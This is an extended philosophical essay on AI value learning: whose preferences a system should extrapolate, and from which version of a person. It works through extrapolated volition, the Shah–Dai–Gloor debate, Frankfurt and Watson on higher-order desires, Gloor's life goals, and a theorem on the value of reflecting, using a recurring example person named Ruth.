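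An AI system could respect this by leaving such decisions to her. Yudkowsky's proposal partly does so by keeping options open where a person's future choices are unpredictable, and he imagines people's direct votes taking over once they are wise enough. But a system that could confidently predict Ruth's choice might act on the prediction before she chose. If choosing is part of what gives her life its value, an accurate prediction would not be an adequate substitute for choosing.

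The idealised self may also be too different from the person it is supposed to advise. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and it can't explain why in terms he understands. It tells him choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone mad.

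The philosopher David Sobel raised a related objection to ideal-advisor theories, which define a person's good as what a perfectly informed version of them would want for them. Such an advisor might find the ordinary person's life so limited, compared with its own, that it recommended death. A reader commenting on Arbital's page suggested allowing the advisor only the knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources, so that it would see them as misinformed instead of hopeless. That might prevent the recommendation, but somebody would have to decide how much time and what resources to allow, and a person could learn far more in ten thousand years than in ten.

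### Taking small steps

Christiano replied to Carlsmith that nobody has to choose the final idealisation at the start. People can take small steps, with those at each stage approving the next. They might first remove the risk of extinction or end a destructive conflict, then leave the next decision to the people living in the improved situation, who would be better placed to make it.

Ruth's first step might be a good night's sleep, followed by a month away from work and then half a year of reading and conversation. Before each step, Ruth as she is then decides whether she trusts the person she would become more than she trusts herself. This deals with much of the problem of brainwashing, because few people who understood what a cult would do to them would agree to it beforehand, even if it could make them grateful afterwards.

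Approval in advance can still leave more than one route open. After her month away from work, Ruth might be equally willing to spend the summer in a house full of writers or on a course in field botany. If she had two acceptable options at each of ten steps, there would be 1,024 possible routes, and the method doesn't ensure that they all lead to the same place.

Trust may also fail to carry across a series of steps. Today's Ruth might trust the Ruth of next year, who trusts the Ruth of the year after, and so on to someone whom today's Ruth would not trust. If each step carried an independent 1% chance that she would approve a mistake, the chance of her approving at least one over a hundred steps would be about 63%. She could insist on approving every step now, but that would limit her to changes she can already understand.

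Christiano acknowledged some of these limits. He offered the method as a useful heuristic, and thought its simple version would quickly lose its value once people had fixed the most obvious problems with their situation. He also accepted that even the simple steps involve value judgements, because a person's desires conflict and different steps could favour different ones. The method works best for the early steps, which begin with Ruth's current judgement about whom to trust. At that stage she is tired and short of time, and almost any version of her would agree on what to do about it.

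### Whom to extrapolate

A designer who idealises people also has to decide which people to idealise. Yudkowsky begins with the billions alive when the system starts, and their extrapolated volitions determine whether chimpanzees are included. A system that started a century earlier would have extrapolated different people, with different views about race, women and animals. The starting date hardly matters if those differences would disappear with enough knowledge and thought. Otherwise, the time version of the arbitrariness objection applies to humanity as much as to Ruth.

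Arbital defends the choice by considering the alternatives. One reason it gives for leaving out other mammals is that extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as to rule over other suffering animals. Another is that including them might be a mistake that would be hard to reverse, whereas people's extrapolated volitions can include them later if people would want that after enough reflection. The living could likewise choose to include the dead. Arbital's example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who can't object if he is left out.

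But as the exposition points out, both of its arguments about mammals would also justify a much smaller base. The system's builders could extrapolate only their own volitions, arguing that including everyone else might be a mistake and that other people's volitions might contain something terrible. If including everyone were right, the builders' extrapolated volitions would lead the system to do so.

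The defence of using living people as the base therefore rests on fairness and politics. Unlike animals and the dead, living people can support, tolerate or oppose the project. The exposition describes the living as a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without negotiating. Everyone can agree to it before they know what their extrapolated volitions would be, which removes a reason to fight over the system.

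This gives builders a sensible reason to include everyone who might otherwise try to stop them, but the exposition also includes infants and uncontacted tribes, who can't. It says that ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, that they will live in the future the system creates, that their relatives might object, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. Some of these reasons also apply to beings outside the base, since people born next year will live in that future too and animals may suffer in it.

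In a comment on the page, one reader lists other bases people might propose, including everyone who has ever lived, future generations, and living people weighted by their present influence. The reader doubts that any stands out enough to end the argument. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are among those most able to obstruct the project. If the aim is to avoid conflict, equal weights aren't obviously the best way to do so.

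The base can also matter because of a small minority. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that for the rest hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. Some proposals for combining people's wishes begin from what would happen if the system chose a dictator at random. The other 99% would then face an expected value of

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

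where zero means getting nothing. They would do better to give the minority all the world's resources in return for a promise to do no harm. In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky credited this objection to Thomas Cederborg and agreed that it ruled out the random dictator as a baseline. Designers can choose a different rule for combining wishes, or a different base, but either change would alter the result.

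The exposition also allows the contributors a limited veto. Their own extrapolated volitions, weighted by contribution, would vote yes or no on the result for everyone. If they voted no, the system would try again without the parts of anyone's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' volitions rejected that result too, the system would shut down. This veto could prevent a disaster, but it relies on a second base, the contributors, which the argument from equality does not support.

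The programmers choose where the process starts, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that something as accidental as a bird chirping outside their window, or a science fiction novel, might change humanity's destiny. He began thinking about extrapolated volition when he read Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. The origin version of the arbitrariness objection is about accidents like these, and he answers it by accepting them, provided that the future is good.

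### Who sets the ideal conditions

The people whose preferences are extrapolated can at least have a say in how the system idealises them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, observe that many fields define idealised preferences as those a person would have with rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time. They argue that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Some people may think they learn what they really want when life is eventful and their feelings are strong, and there is evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Ruth might trust what she wants on the way home from a concert more than what she concludes sitting quietly at her desk. A system that idealised her by removing strong emotion would impose someone else's idea of her best self.

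Franklin and colleagues conclude that the definition of idealised preferences depends on the person's meta-preferences, but they don't say which version of the person has the meta-preferences that count. An idealised Ruth can't choose the conditions for her own idealisation, because she doesn't exist until somebody has chosen them. If the choice is to be Ruth's, her present self has to make it, at least for the first step, and the idealised self then gets its authority from the present self it was supposed to correct.

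Ruth's current preferences also cover how she changes. Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences from preferences about how preferences form. People may welcome learning and deliberate work on their character but object to subliminal influence, even if it would leave them with preferences they approve of. Ruth could therefore allow a system to extrapolate what she would want after reading widely, but forbid it to consider what she would want after taking a drug that made botany irresistible. The researcher Lukas Gloor calls a person's plan for such further thinking a reflection strategy.

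Carlsmith doubts that people's present views about idealisation should have so much authority. Someone might endorse a process that locked in their current beliefs before they had learned much, and the mistakes that made idealisation attractive would then become permanent. He also asks why a wish about one's wishes should outrank the wishes themselves. Franklin and colleagues partly agree, and say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. If Ruth only slightly wishes she wanted the feed less, but badly wants it after a hard day, her meta-preference doesn't settle what a system should do, and the designer still has to decide how much weight to give each preference.

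The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a further objection in 2018 while arguing with a friend about contradictions in moral preferences. The friend thought a much more intelligent version of Ngo could not tolerate such contradictions. Ngo answered that this version might still consist of loosely connected parts, as people do, and that there may be no canonical way to scale up a human. If so, "thinking faster" could refer to more than one change. A designer could strengthen either Ruth's capacity for slow, deliberate argument or the quick intuitions that guide her writing, and the two resulting Ruths might disagree.

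Ngo has since said that he now holds something close to the view he was criticising, that intelligence has a simple underlying theory. Such a theory might describe what all very intelligent minds have in common without showing which of them is the right continuation of Ruth. Her meta-preferences could help identify the right one, but only where she has them. She can say that she trusts herself more when rested than when tired, but she probably has no opinion on how to divide a thousand times as many neurons between argument and intuition, so any answer a system used would have to come from someone else.

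## The 2018 exchange on starting from the current self

In 2018, commenters on *What is ambitious value learning?* discussed whether a system could begin with a person's current self. The post opened a series in which Rohin Shah meant to argue that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong aim. Shah mainly discussed the question with Lukas Gloor and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had long written about the philosophical side of AI safety. Shah suggested starting from the current self and remarked that doing so might look arbitrary.

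### Different lives, different values

Dai began by asking whether Shah's data came only from questioning people and watching them in real situations, or also from invented environments with false memories. Shah replied that he meant the invented environments, and added a clarifying sentence to his post.

Shah had set aside distributional shift, the risk that a system meets situations unlike its data, but Dai then pointed out that the people in the simulations would have a similar problem. Someone given different life experiences in a simulation would be a different person with different values, so learning a complete and consistent utility function this way seemed impossible to him.

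We can write $v(m, e)$ for the values of a person with past $m$ who then has further experiences $e$. Dai objects that $v$ changes with $m$, so a system that varies $m$ freely has no single set of values to find.

Shah said he didn't plan to tackle this issue in the series, but he suggested one approach. The experimenter could keep the current person's real memories and invent only what happens after today. All the person's experiences up to now would count as part of them. In the notation above, the experimenter fixes $m$ at the person's actual past, $m_0$, and varies only $e$.

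He didn't think this made the larger project workable. He wrote that if different experiences make a different person with different values, that is a very good reason to think the search for a person's true utility function is doomed, along with any other design in which an AI system maximises expected utility. He later explained that by "true utility function" he meant a single function that would lead to the best outcome if a system maximised it perfectly. He regarded the inconsistency of human values and their dependence on experience as the same problem.

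One commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that if experience changes people's values in ways we can understand, a system might learn the distribution of people's values even though individuals change. That would help with prediction, but it wouldn't determine what the system should do for one person. The system might learn that Ruth has a 60% chance of becoming a novelist and a 40% chance of restoring peat bogs, and still not know which to help her with now.

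### Dai's two-stage scheme

Dai thought the situation might not be so bad, and imagined learning the utility function in two stages. The AI system would first ask how the current person wants their life to go while they work out what they value. They might want a safe and supportive place to think, other people to talk to, and help with philosophical problems. The system would assist and provide safeguards, but otherwise nothing would push hard on the person's views. It would then use the person's wishes to work out a range of future lives they would prefer, and learn the full utility function only from those lives.

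Ruth might ask for a year without the feed, a reading group that includes two people who dislike novels, and a rule that the system may answer her questions but not start arguments. The system would simulate many versions of that year and the years after it, and learn from who Ruth becomes in them. It would ignore the versions in which she joins a cult or spends the year on the sofa with her phone.

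Shah's suggestion didn't specify which simulated futures to use. If the experimenter sends most of the simulated Ruths on a botany course, the system will learn mostly from botanists. Dai's scheme fills this gap by letting the current Ruth set the conditions for which futures count. Christiano's small steps also rely on a person's own judgement, but each later Ruth is asked to approve the next change.

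Shah replied that the scheme was still a kind of ambitious value learning, with part of the structure built in. He compared it to AlphaGo Zero, though he called the analogy mediocre. That program taught itself the board game Go but searched for moves by a method its designers supplied. Dai's system would use a very small part of everything Ruth might do, namely her answers about how she wants her life to go, and her behaviour in the futures those answers select.

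The scheme therefore has a mistake model. As Shah put it, anything people do could be a mistake, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most mistake models and could work, but that it might be wrong. For example, people say they want autonomy and freedom from manipulation, when they might have been better off letting the AI system argue with them about what they care about.

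Dai found the comparison helpful but a bit of a stretch, because he thought he was "almost certainly" mistaken about how he wanted his life to go, or at least not choosing the best option. He wanted freedom from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI system make arguments to him about his values safely and with good results. If he knew how, he might well let it, and avoid the trouble and risk of working out his values alone.

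This concession weakens the argument that people know best how their lives should go, but it suggests another reason for the scheme. Dai can say that following people's wishes is a sensible precaution while nobody knows a safer method. A patient can be right to refuse an operation when no competent surgeon is available, even though a good surgeon could help. Likewise, Ruth's rule against the system starting arguments might keep her from hearing one that would improve her life, but she can't yet tell which arguments would help her and which would harm her.

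But a precaution should be open to change when the danger passes. If the system treated Ruth's first answer as infallible, it would keep the rule even after she found a safe way to let it argue with her. Dai described the idea only briefly and didn't say whether she could revise the conditions as she learned more.

Shah agreed that the mistake model was incorrect and that the system would not find the true utility function. He thought it might still find one close enough to give us a great future. That is possible, but he warns in his own post that even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results. A function could include everything Ruth values except her sister, and a powerful system maximising it might give her an excellent life as a writer in which the two never meet.

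Dai also mentioned the alternative of building an AI system that is very good at answering philosophical questions, including confused ones, and asking it, "What is my utility function?" If Ruth asked this, the system would have to decide whether "my" meant the woman who scrolls, the woman who wants to write, or the woman she would become after ten years of study. It would therefore still have to choose a starting point to answer her.

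### Gloor's reflective goals and Shah's remark

Gloor thought Shah's claim about a doomed framework was too strong, because it seemed trivially true to him that many other histories would have made him a different person. He had read the philosopher Peter Singer before Yudkowsky, and might have had different values if he had read them in the opposite order. He might also have been less single-minded about altruism if it had taken him a couple more years to discover effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He thought Shah's suggestion to start from the current person dealt with both examples.

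He also explained that by his values he meant his reflective life goals, which he identified with more strongly than he thought was usual. He identified much less with what an observer would infer from his behaviour in many environments, such as wanting other people's esteem, a comfortable life, romance, and either a purpose or enough distractions not to miss having one. He accepted that in some sense he cared about these things too, but where he could, he would change himself to pursue his chosen ideals more efficiently. He thought this mattered for the same reason that we don't count cognitive biases as values. Gloor later developed these ideas into a framework for thinking about life goals.

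Starting from current reflective preferences therefore combines Shah's choice of the whole person as they are now, including their habits, with Gloor's choice of the goals that person endorses. A system that followed only Shah's suggestion could simulate Ruth as she is tonight in many possible futures and conclude from her behaviour that she values the feed.

In reply, Shah said he suspected that some people were worried about taking the current self as a starting point, since that seemed "somewhat arbitrary". He didn't say who they were or argue for their view. He said that if Gloor was fine with that starting point, the major concern was that a person's values would still be underdetermined from that point on. He had read Dai as saying this applied even to reflective life goals. Someone who hears a convincing moral argument A but not B would end up with different goals from someone who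 hears B but not A.

Gloor agreed that this seemed broadly correct. But he hoped that, as long as no outside pressure was steering him in ways that weren't meant to help, the order in which he encountered new arguments would very rarely decide whether something he now considered very important stayed important or stopped mattering completely. He also hoped his possible final values would cluster around what he already cared about most. He admitted it was tricky to weigh preserving his goals against staying open to philosophical progress.

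A system could deal with Shah's example by telling the person both arguments. The harder case is someone who hears both and reaches a different conclusion depending on which came first. If A and B were evidence about a factual hypothesis $H$, an ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion either way, because

$$P(H \mid A, B) = \frac{P(A, B \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(A, B)}$$

and nothing on the right depends on the order. Another commenter raised a related hope, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson's work on why rational people disagree. People who reason well and share the same origins should come to agree, so perhaps experience would not pull their values apart. Shah answered that this treats human values as an empirical fact that people can have beliefs about, which he considered at least controversial. If Ruth's goals are partly something she decides on, the formula doesn't apply to them,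 and Gloor's hope depends on how people actually respond to arguments.

### Four versions of the objection

Shah's phrase could refer to at least four complaints, and his suggestion to count all past experiences as part of the person affects them differently.

| Version | Example | Effect of Shah's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Ruth wants to write because her aunt gave her a novel when she was eleven. If her aunt had bought her a field guide instead, the system would be learning from a botanist. | The aunt's present is part of who Ruth is, so the botanist counts as someone else. |
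| Time | The system starts in October, when Ruth wants to write. In March she wanted a promotion, and by next spring she may want something else. | The system starts from whichever Ruth exists on the day someone switches it on. |
| Part | Ruth says she wants to write, but she scrolls on most nights. A system that starts from her stated goal closes the feed, and one that starts from her habits leaves it open. | Tonight's Ruth has both the goal and the habit, so the designer still has to choose. |
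| Path | Ruth reads an essay on finishing what one starts, then one on peat bogs, and carries on with her novel. If she had read about the bogs first, she would have joined a botany course and felt bound to finish that. | Both Ruths start from tonight, so their results still differ. |

The suggestion settles the origin version by stipulating that Ruth is the woman with her actual history, so the woman who got the field guide is no longer a rival source of evidence about her. This is a natural definition for a system meant to help Ruth, since the botanist doesn't exist and won't have to live with what the system does. But it gives no reason to think that Ruth's history left her with good values. If a man's family taught him to despise his neighbours, his contempt is part of him under the same definition.

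In the earlier notation, the origin version compares $v(m_0, e)$ with $v(m', e)$, where $m'$ is some other past, and Shah's suggestion excludes $m'$. The path version compares $v(m_0, e_1)$ with $v(m_0, e_2)$. Both terms already have the same past, so fixing the past changes nothing. Dai's scheme helps somewhat because it removes futures that Ruth would not choose, but she could choose a year of reading without deciding which of the two essays comes first.

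### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

People call a choice arbitrary when nobody has a reason for it, when chance produced it, or when a trivial difference would have greatly changed the result. These often go together, but they don't have to. A court can have a good reason for picking jurors by lot. If a clerk always gives the only permit to the first applicant in alphabetical order, chance plays no part, but the alphabet is no reason to prefer that applicant. A school may have good reasons for setting a pass mark of 50, even though one mark can decide whether a student gets into university.

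On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2020), Shah used "arbitrary" to mean lacking a reason. He was discussing the many pairs of planner and reward function that fit the same behaviour, and said that a reward function learned only by matching behaviour would be "basically pretty arbitrary".

Gloor's example of reading Singer before Yudkowsky is about chance. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* considers a similar worry about evolution. It examines how arguments that use evolutionary origins to cast doubt on moral beliefs affect the main technical approaches to alignment. An accidental cause doesn't by itself show that nobody has a reason to act on the resulting value. Ruth's aunt may have picked the novel because it was on sale, but Ruth can still have good reasons for wanting to write.

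The path version is mainly about whether small differences have large effects, and so is Gloor's hope that the order of arguments will rarely matter much. This is partly an empirical question. With the simulations that Shah imagined, an experimenter could give tonight's Ruth the same twenty essays in a thousand different orders. If she still wanted to write in 990 of them, the order would hardly matter. If she wanted to write in 500 and restore peat bogs in the other 500, it would matter a lot. The experimenter would still have to choose how long to run the simulations and what to count as a large difference. For example, a Ruth who writes novels and one who writes plays might count as the same result or as different ones.

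The part version is mainly a request for a reason why Ruth's goals should outrank her habits. It would remain even if her goals and habits had never changed and no accident had shaped them, because the designer would still have to say which counts. The time version can also be a request for a reason, but it becomes a complaint about small differences if Ruth's goals change from week to week. A reply therefore has to address the specific complaint. Showing that Ruth's goals are stable would help with the path version, but not with the part version.

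### Why no procedure is neutral

A common reply to all four versions is that every procedure needs a starting point. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports this reply, because even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour doesn't determine their values without an added assumption.

If a designer tries to avoid privileging tonight's Ruth by averaging over all the lives she could have had, the average depends on how the designer lists those lives. Half of the Ruths have a novelist for a mother if the list gives novelist and accountant as equally likely jobs, but only a tenth do if it gives ten equally likely jobs. The designer could use the real frequencies of jobs, but would then have to choose a country and a year, and decide which of Ruth's other circumstances to vary.

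Another hope is that there is one correct mistake model and that someone can discover it. In the comments under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah suggested that "true utility function" could mean the function that encodes the best actions for the best possible universe. He wanted to avoid the objection that people are too inconsistent to have a true utility function. In theory, someone could rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function that makes it optimal.

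A commenter found this as obscure as the original phrase, because ranking the sequences would involve many difficult judgements, and whoever did it would always worry about making a mistake by a standard that nobody can properly describe. Shah replied that he was assuming there was a best way to make those judgements, but that it didn't have to be independent of human judgement. But if it does depend on human judgement, the designer has to say whose judgement and when it is made, since Ruth might rank the same lives differently tonight than she would have last March.

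The reply that every procedure has to start somewhere answers someone who rejects the current self only because it isn't neutral, since none of the alternatives is neutral either. But it gives no reason to choose the current self over those alternatives. A designer who starts from Ruth's habits, her idealised self or the answers she gave last year can give the same reply.

Someone who defends the current self needs a reason that doesn't apply equally to the alternatives, and Dai's caution provides one. Ruth as she is tonight can set limits on what the system does to her and object if it misunderstands them. Her habits can't, and neither can an idealised self that exists only as a prediction. This is a good reason to let her control the process of working out her values, but a much weaker reason to maximise whatever she wants tonight, since Dai himself expected to be mistaken.

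Caution also doesn't settle the objection about which part of a person to start from, because Ruth's objections to the system may come from her habits as well as her goals. She could tell it to close the feed at nine, then tell it at half past nine to open the feed again. Gloor would have the system follow the goal she identifies with. That might suit Gloor, who would willingly change himself to serve his goals better, but he thought his attitude was unusual. Ruth may sincerely want to write without thinking that this desire is any more truly her own than her desire to sit on the sofa and read the feed.

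## Whether reflective goals should outrank other wants

Ruth wants to write and she also wants to scroll, and both wants are hers. The part version of the objection is that it would be arbitrary for a system to side with her want to write. Philosophers worked on a similar question long before anyone tried to build a value learner, to explain how a person can act intentionally and still, in some sense, against their own will.

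### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire (meta-preferences). He used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who have the same physical craving and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition, meaning that he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Records of when the two men take the drug would look the same,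 but on Frankfurt's account the men differ greatly because the unwilling addict sides with one of his desires.

A designer who adopted this account would need the system to ask people which desires they want to act on, rather than which desires they want to have. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but has no wish to take it. Similarly, Ruth might want to feel the pull of the feed, without acting on it, because a character in her novel can't put his phone down. If asked whether she wants to want the feed, she would truthfully say yes, and a system that relied on that answer would open it for her.

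Frankfurt was explaining what makes someone a person, so his account doesn't cover what others should do for the unwilling addict. He accepts that both of the addict's desires are his own. A designer has to add the claim that helping someone means supporting the desire they side with, and the objection that it is arbitrary to favor one part of a person applies to that claim.

### Why stop at the second level?

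Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. If Ruth's wish to write conflicts with her wish to scroll, a further wish about which should win is a third desire, and nobody has yet shown that it has special authority. Looking for a still higher desire doesn't help. Ruth may want her wish to write to win, but also wish that she cared less about whether it does and were easier on herself in the evenings. A system that stops at the second level closes the feed and one that stops at the third may leave it open, so the designer needs a reason to stop at either.

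Frankfurt answered in a later essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), which *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) cites as a development of his original idea. He compared the problem to checking a sum. A person could keep checking forever, but she has a good reason to stop once she is confident that another check would give the same answer. In the same way, someone can commit herself to a desire without reservation, believing that further thought would not change her mind. She is then wholehearted, and it no longer matters how many levels of desire she could have gone through.

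Watson preferred to distinguish valuing from desiring. To value something is to judge it good, and he follows Plato in treating these judgements as a source of motivation separate from appetites and emotions. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet but see no value in it. More often, people do value what they desire, but desire it more strongly than they think it deserves. Since Ruth's judgement is about how to spend an evening rather than about her desires, Watson doesn't need a hierarchy of desires.

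The three accounts would have a value learner measure different things.

| Account | What the system would measure | What it might ask Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order volitions | Which desire she wants to act on | When you want to write and to scroll, which do you want to win? |
| Wholeheartedness | Whether she has reservations about her answer, and whether it survives more thought | Does anything make you hesitate? (Then the same question a month later.) |
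| Valuing | What she judges worthwhile when she is calm and honest with herself, and why | If you lost all interest in the feed, would you have lost anything good? |

The last question comes from Watson's contrast between two men who give up sex. One thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees nothing good in acting on them. The other thinks sex is good but that celibacy would make his life more fulfilling. Only the second thinks he is giving something up. If Ruth is like the first man, a system can close her feed without taking away anything she values. But if she enjoys the jokes and the news of old friends, she loses something when the system closes it, even if she is right to prefer writing.

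Watson distinguishes valuing from desiring by where a want comes from. The same wish to eat can come from hunger, the pleasure of eating, or concern for one's health. So even a complete list of what Ruth wants would not show what she values. The system would also have to learn why she wants each thing.

Each account has trouble with some people. Someone could brainwash Ruth into being wholehearted. She might also never be wholehearted about anything, and then the measure would give the system no instructions. Watson later conceded that people sometimes throw themselves into things they don't think best because they love doing them. If Ruth thinks writing is the better way to spend an evening but scrolls happily and without regret, her judgement may not be what she most cares about.

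There is still good reason to let Ruth's judgement, rather than her craving, decide how she spends an evening. When she judges, she can take into account both the novel and how much she enjoys the feed, while her craving for the feed doesn't reflect the novel's appeal. This reason holds only if she has considered the pleasure of the feed rather than just dismissing it.

### Life goals

In 2018, Gloor commented that he identified with his reflective goals, but he was describing only himself. By 2022 he had developed this into a framework for thinking about what matters to people in general, built around what he calls life goals. A life goal is something a person wants for its own sake and has succeeded in pursuing with an optimising mindset. She tries to keep the goal from changing, pursues it in every part of her life, not just at work, and looks for better ways to achieve it, including by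 changing her own psychology.

Gloor contrasts life goals with life plans, which people pursue in a more limited way and usually to meet some need. A doctor has a life plan if she cares a great deal about saving lives on the ward but never asks whether another career or a donation would save more. The word "succeeded" in the definition matters because people deceive themselves. Someone may pursue comfort and approval while mainly protecting her belief that she cares about a cause.

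Gloor thinks people adopt life goals much as they decide whether to go skiing for the weekend. They imagine each option and keep redescribing both until one feels right. Someone who chooses skiing comes to see staying at home as lazy and boring instead of warm and cosy. For a life goal, a person imagines her future with and without it, and commits to the one she feels most satisfied choosing now, even if she doesn't expect it to make her happiest. Once she has adopted the goal, it can become independent of the needs that first made it attractive. An altruist who joined a cause partly for companionship may keep working for it after her friends have left.

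If people choose goals this way, we should expect them to choose different ones, because they differ in temperament, history and relationships, and notice different options. Gloor also thinks that ideas such as "a good life for me" or "doing good impartially" are under-defined, with several defensible interpretations. One person may organise her life around surviving as long as possible, while another accepts death and enjoys the decades she has. He sees no further fact that would show either to be mistaken.

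Gloor, a moral anti-realist, doesn't believe in moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. He still gives life goals authority because he thinks that what is good for someone has to appeal to them by their own standards, and a life goal is what matters most to them by those standards. He argues partly by elimination, having rejected the main alternatives in earlier essays. A reader who believes in objective welfare will not accept his argument.

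Gloor also replies to people who find a commitment arbitrary once they know that others could reasonably choose differently. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, also from 2022, he compares moral goals to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter have different ideas of an ideal body, and a marathon runner who understands this can keep training for marathons. Another athlete might see the same two options and have no idea which to choose. Gloor thinks both reactions are reasonable. The existence of other good options doesn't give the marathon runner a reason to stop or the undecided athlete a reason to start running marathons.

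This supports reflective goals only for people who have them in Gloor's sense, and Ruth may not. She says she wants to write, but she hasn't changed her job or how she spends her evenings to do it, and she might be relieved if the wish went away. By Gloor's definition, her novel looks more like a life plan than a life goal. He admits it is unclear how to extract long-term preferences from people without life goals, since short-term needs strongly influence their plans. His framework therefore leaves the part version of the objection open for these people.

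### Two ways of reflecting

Gloor doesn't think that people should simply act on whatever goals they have now. Some have a life goal of acting on what they would conclude after long reflection. He divides this reflection into two parts. The reflection environment is the set of options available to the person, and the reflection strategy is how the person uses them. His favourite environment is a comfortable house or campus with a superintelligent adviser that tries to be neutral about values and can run simulations, including ones in which copies of the person live other lives.

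Strategies for reflection range from conservative to open-minded. Someone with a conservative strategy protects certain convictions from change while she thinks about the rest, whereas someone with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible before committing to anything. Even the open-minded person eventually has to become more conservative to reach a conclusion.

Imagine Ruth spends a year in such a house. In the conservative version, she decides before she arrives to become a writer. She asks the adviser how other novelists with jobs arranged their weeks, and has it simulate several routines. When she reads an essay on peat bogs, she sees a good setting for a book. She discovers that she writes badly after nine at night, so she plans to write before work and keep the feed for Fridays. At the end of the year, she gives the adviser a statement of her values with the novel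 at the top.

In the open-minded version, the novel is only one possibility. Ruth asks the adviser to simulate three copies of her for ten years: one writes, one restores peat bogs, and one has no project and enjoys her evenings. Each copy writes her a report. She reads the same essay on bogs, and this time it makes her take the second copy's report seriously. After several more months of questions and doubts, she puts restoring bogs at the top of her statement.

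Both versions of Ruth start with the same wants and the same adviser, but they diverge because the conservative Ruth lets the essay affect only how she writes, while the open-minded Ruth lets it affect whether she writes at all. Only the open-minded Ruth seriously considers the life without a project, and only because she thought to ask for it. If Ruth protects her goal from the start, she has already settled the part version of the objection in the goal's favour.

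Gloor calls some of the things that could go wrong in the house "pitfalls." Ruth might have a breakdown, spend centuries in simulated pleasure and forget why she came, or meet an argument that persuades people by exploiting a weakness in how their minds work. Someone outside might tamper with the simulations. Ruth would want to avoid these failures whatever she ended up valuing, and in theory a good enough design could prevent them.

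Judgement calls are different because they may have no correct answer. Ruth has to decide whether to bring other people, whose approval might influence her, and whether to let the adviser enhance her mind. The order in which she hears arguments may matter too. The peace of the house could also affect the result. Gloor points out that people often commit to a cause because it is urgent, and nothing feels urgent while the outside world is paused. Even if a designer removed every pitfall, Ruth could end up with different values depending on how the designer settled these questions.

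Gloor uses this to argue that open-minded reflection isn't automatically better. Someone who sets up this kind of reflection has to make difficult judgement calls about an unfamiliar environment. If she is qualified to make those calls, she may also be qualified to form convictions about moral questions she has thought about for years. He accepts that people who don't yet understand their options should stay open-minded, and he advises most people against either extreme.

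In the comments under *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, a reader doubted that it was safe to form moral convictions while confused about matters as basic as consciousness. The reader also asked how anyone could keep a conviction after hearing a persuasive argument against it, short of refusing to listen. Gloor replied that by a conviction he means little more than high confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that some questions can't wait. For example, people have to decide how far to live for others, and they are already living one way or another while they put off deciding. This is a good defence of Ruth choosing to write this year, but a weaker one of having a powerful system fix the choice for her, because a system that can reverse its actions doesn't require her to be certain.

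### Refining values before acting

Many people would put off an important decision until they had thought about what they wanted. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) offer a proof that this is worthwhile under certain conditions. I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 showing that, for an ideally rational agent, free evidence about the world cannot lower the expected value of a decision. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for learning about one's own values, and claim that the expected gain is strictly positive.

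They begin with the act $A$ that a person currently thinks best, and have her distinguish two ways of doing it that she hadn't thought about separately. After reflection she will give them the values $u_1$ and $u_2$. If $q$ is the probability she then gives to the first way, given that she does $A$, her present valuation $U_0(A)$ has to satisfy

$$U_0(A) = E\big[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\big]$$

London and Mohseni call this the refinement reflection principle. It means that she doesn't expect reflection to make $A$ as a whole look better or worse. They also assume that she thinks both ways of doing $A$ are possible, and gives some probability to their turning out to have different values. The rest follows from the fact that the larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them:

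$$E\big[\max(u_1, u_2)\big] > E\big[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\big] = U_0(A)$$

On the writer's function, an evening of writing scored 9. Ruth now realises that she could write alone at her desk or at a table with a friend who is also writing. She expects one to be worth 11 and the other 7, but doesn't yet know which. She thinks she is equally likely to do either if she doesn't think about it, so writing is still worth 9 on average. If she works out which she prefers, she can choose the one worth 11 and gain 2. If she were certain that the two were equally good, working it out would neither gain nor lose her anything.

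The main theorem assumes that a person loses nothing by reflecting. London and Mohseni then add a fixed loss for each round and assume that later rounds bring smaller and smaller gains. Ruth should continue as long as she expects to gain at least as much from the next round as she loses by it. If she loses 0.5 by thinking for an evening and would gain only 0.2 from the next distinction, she should start writing.

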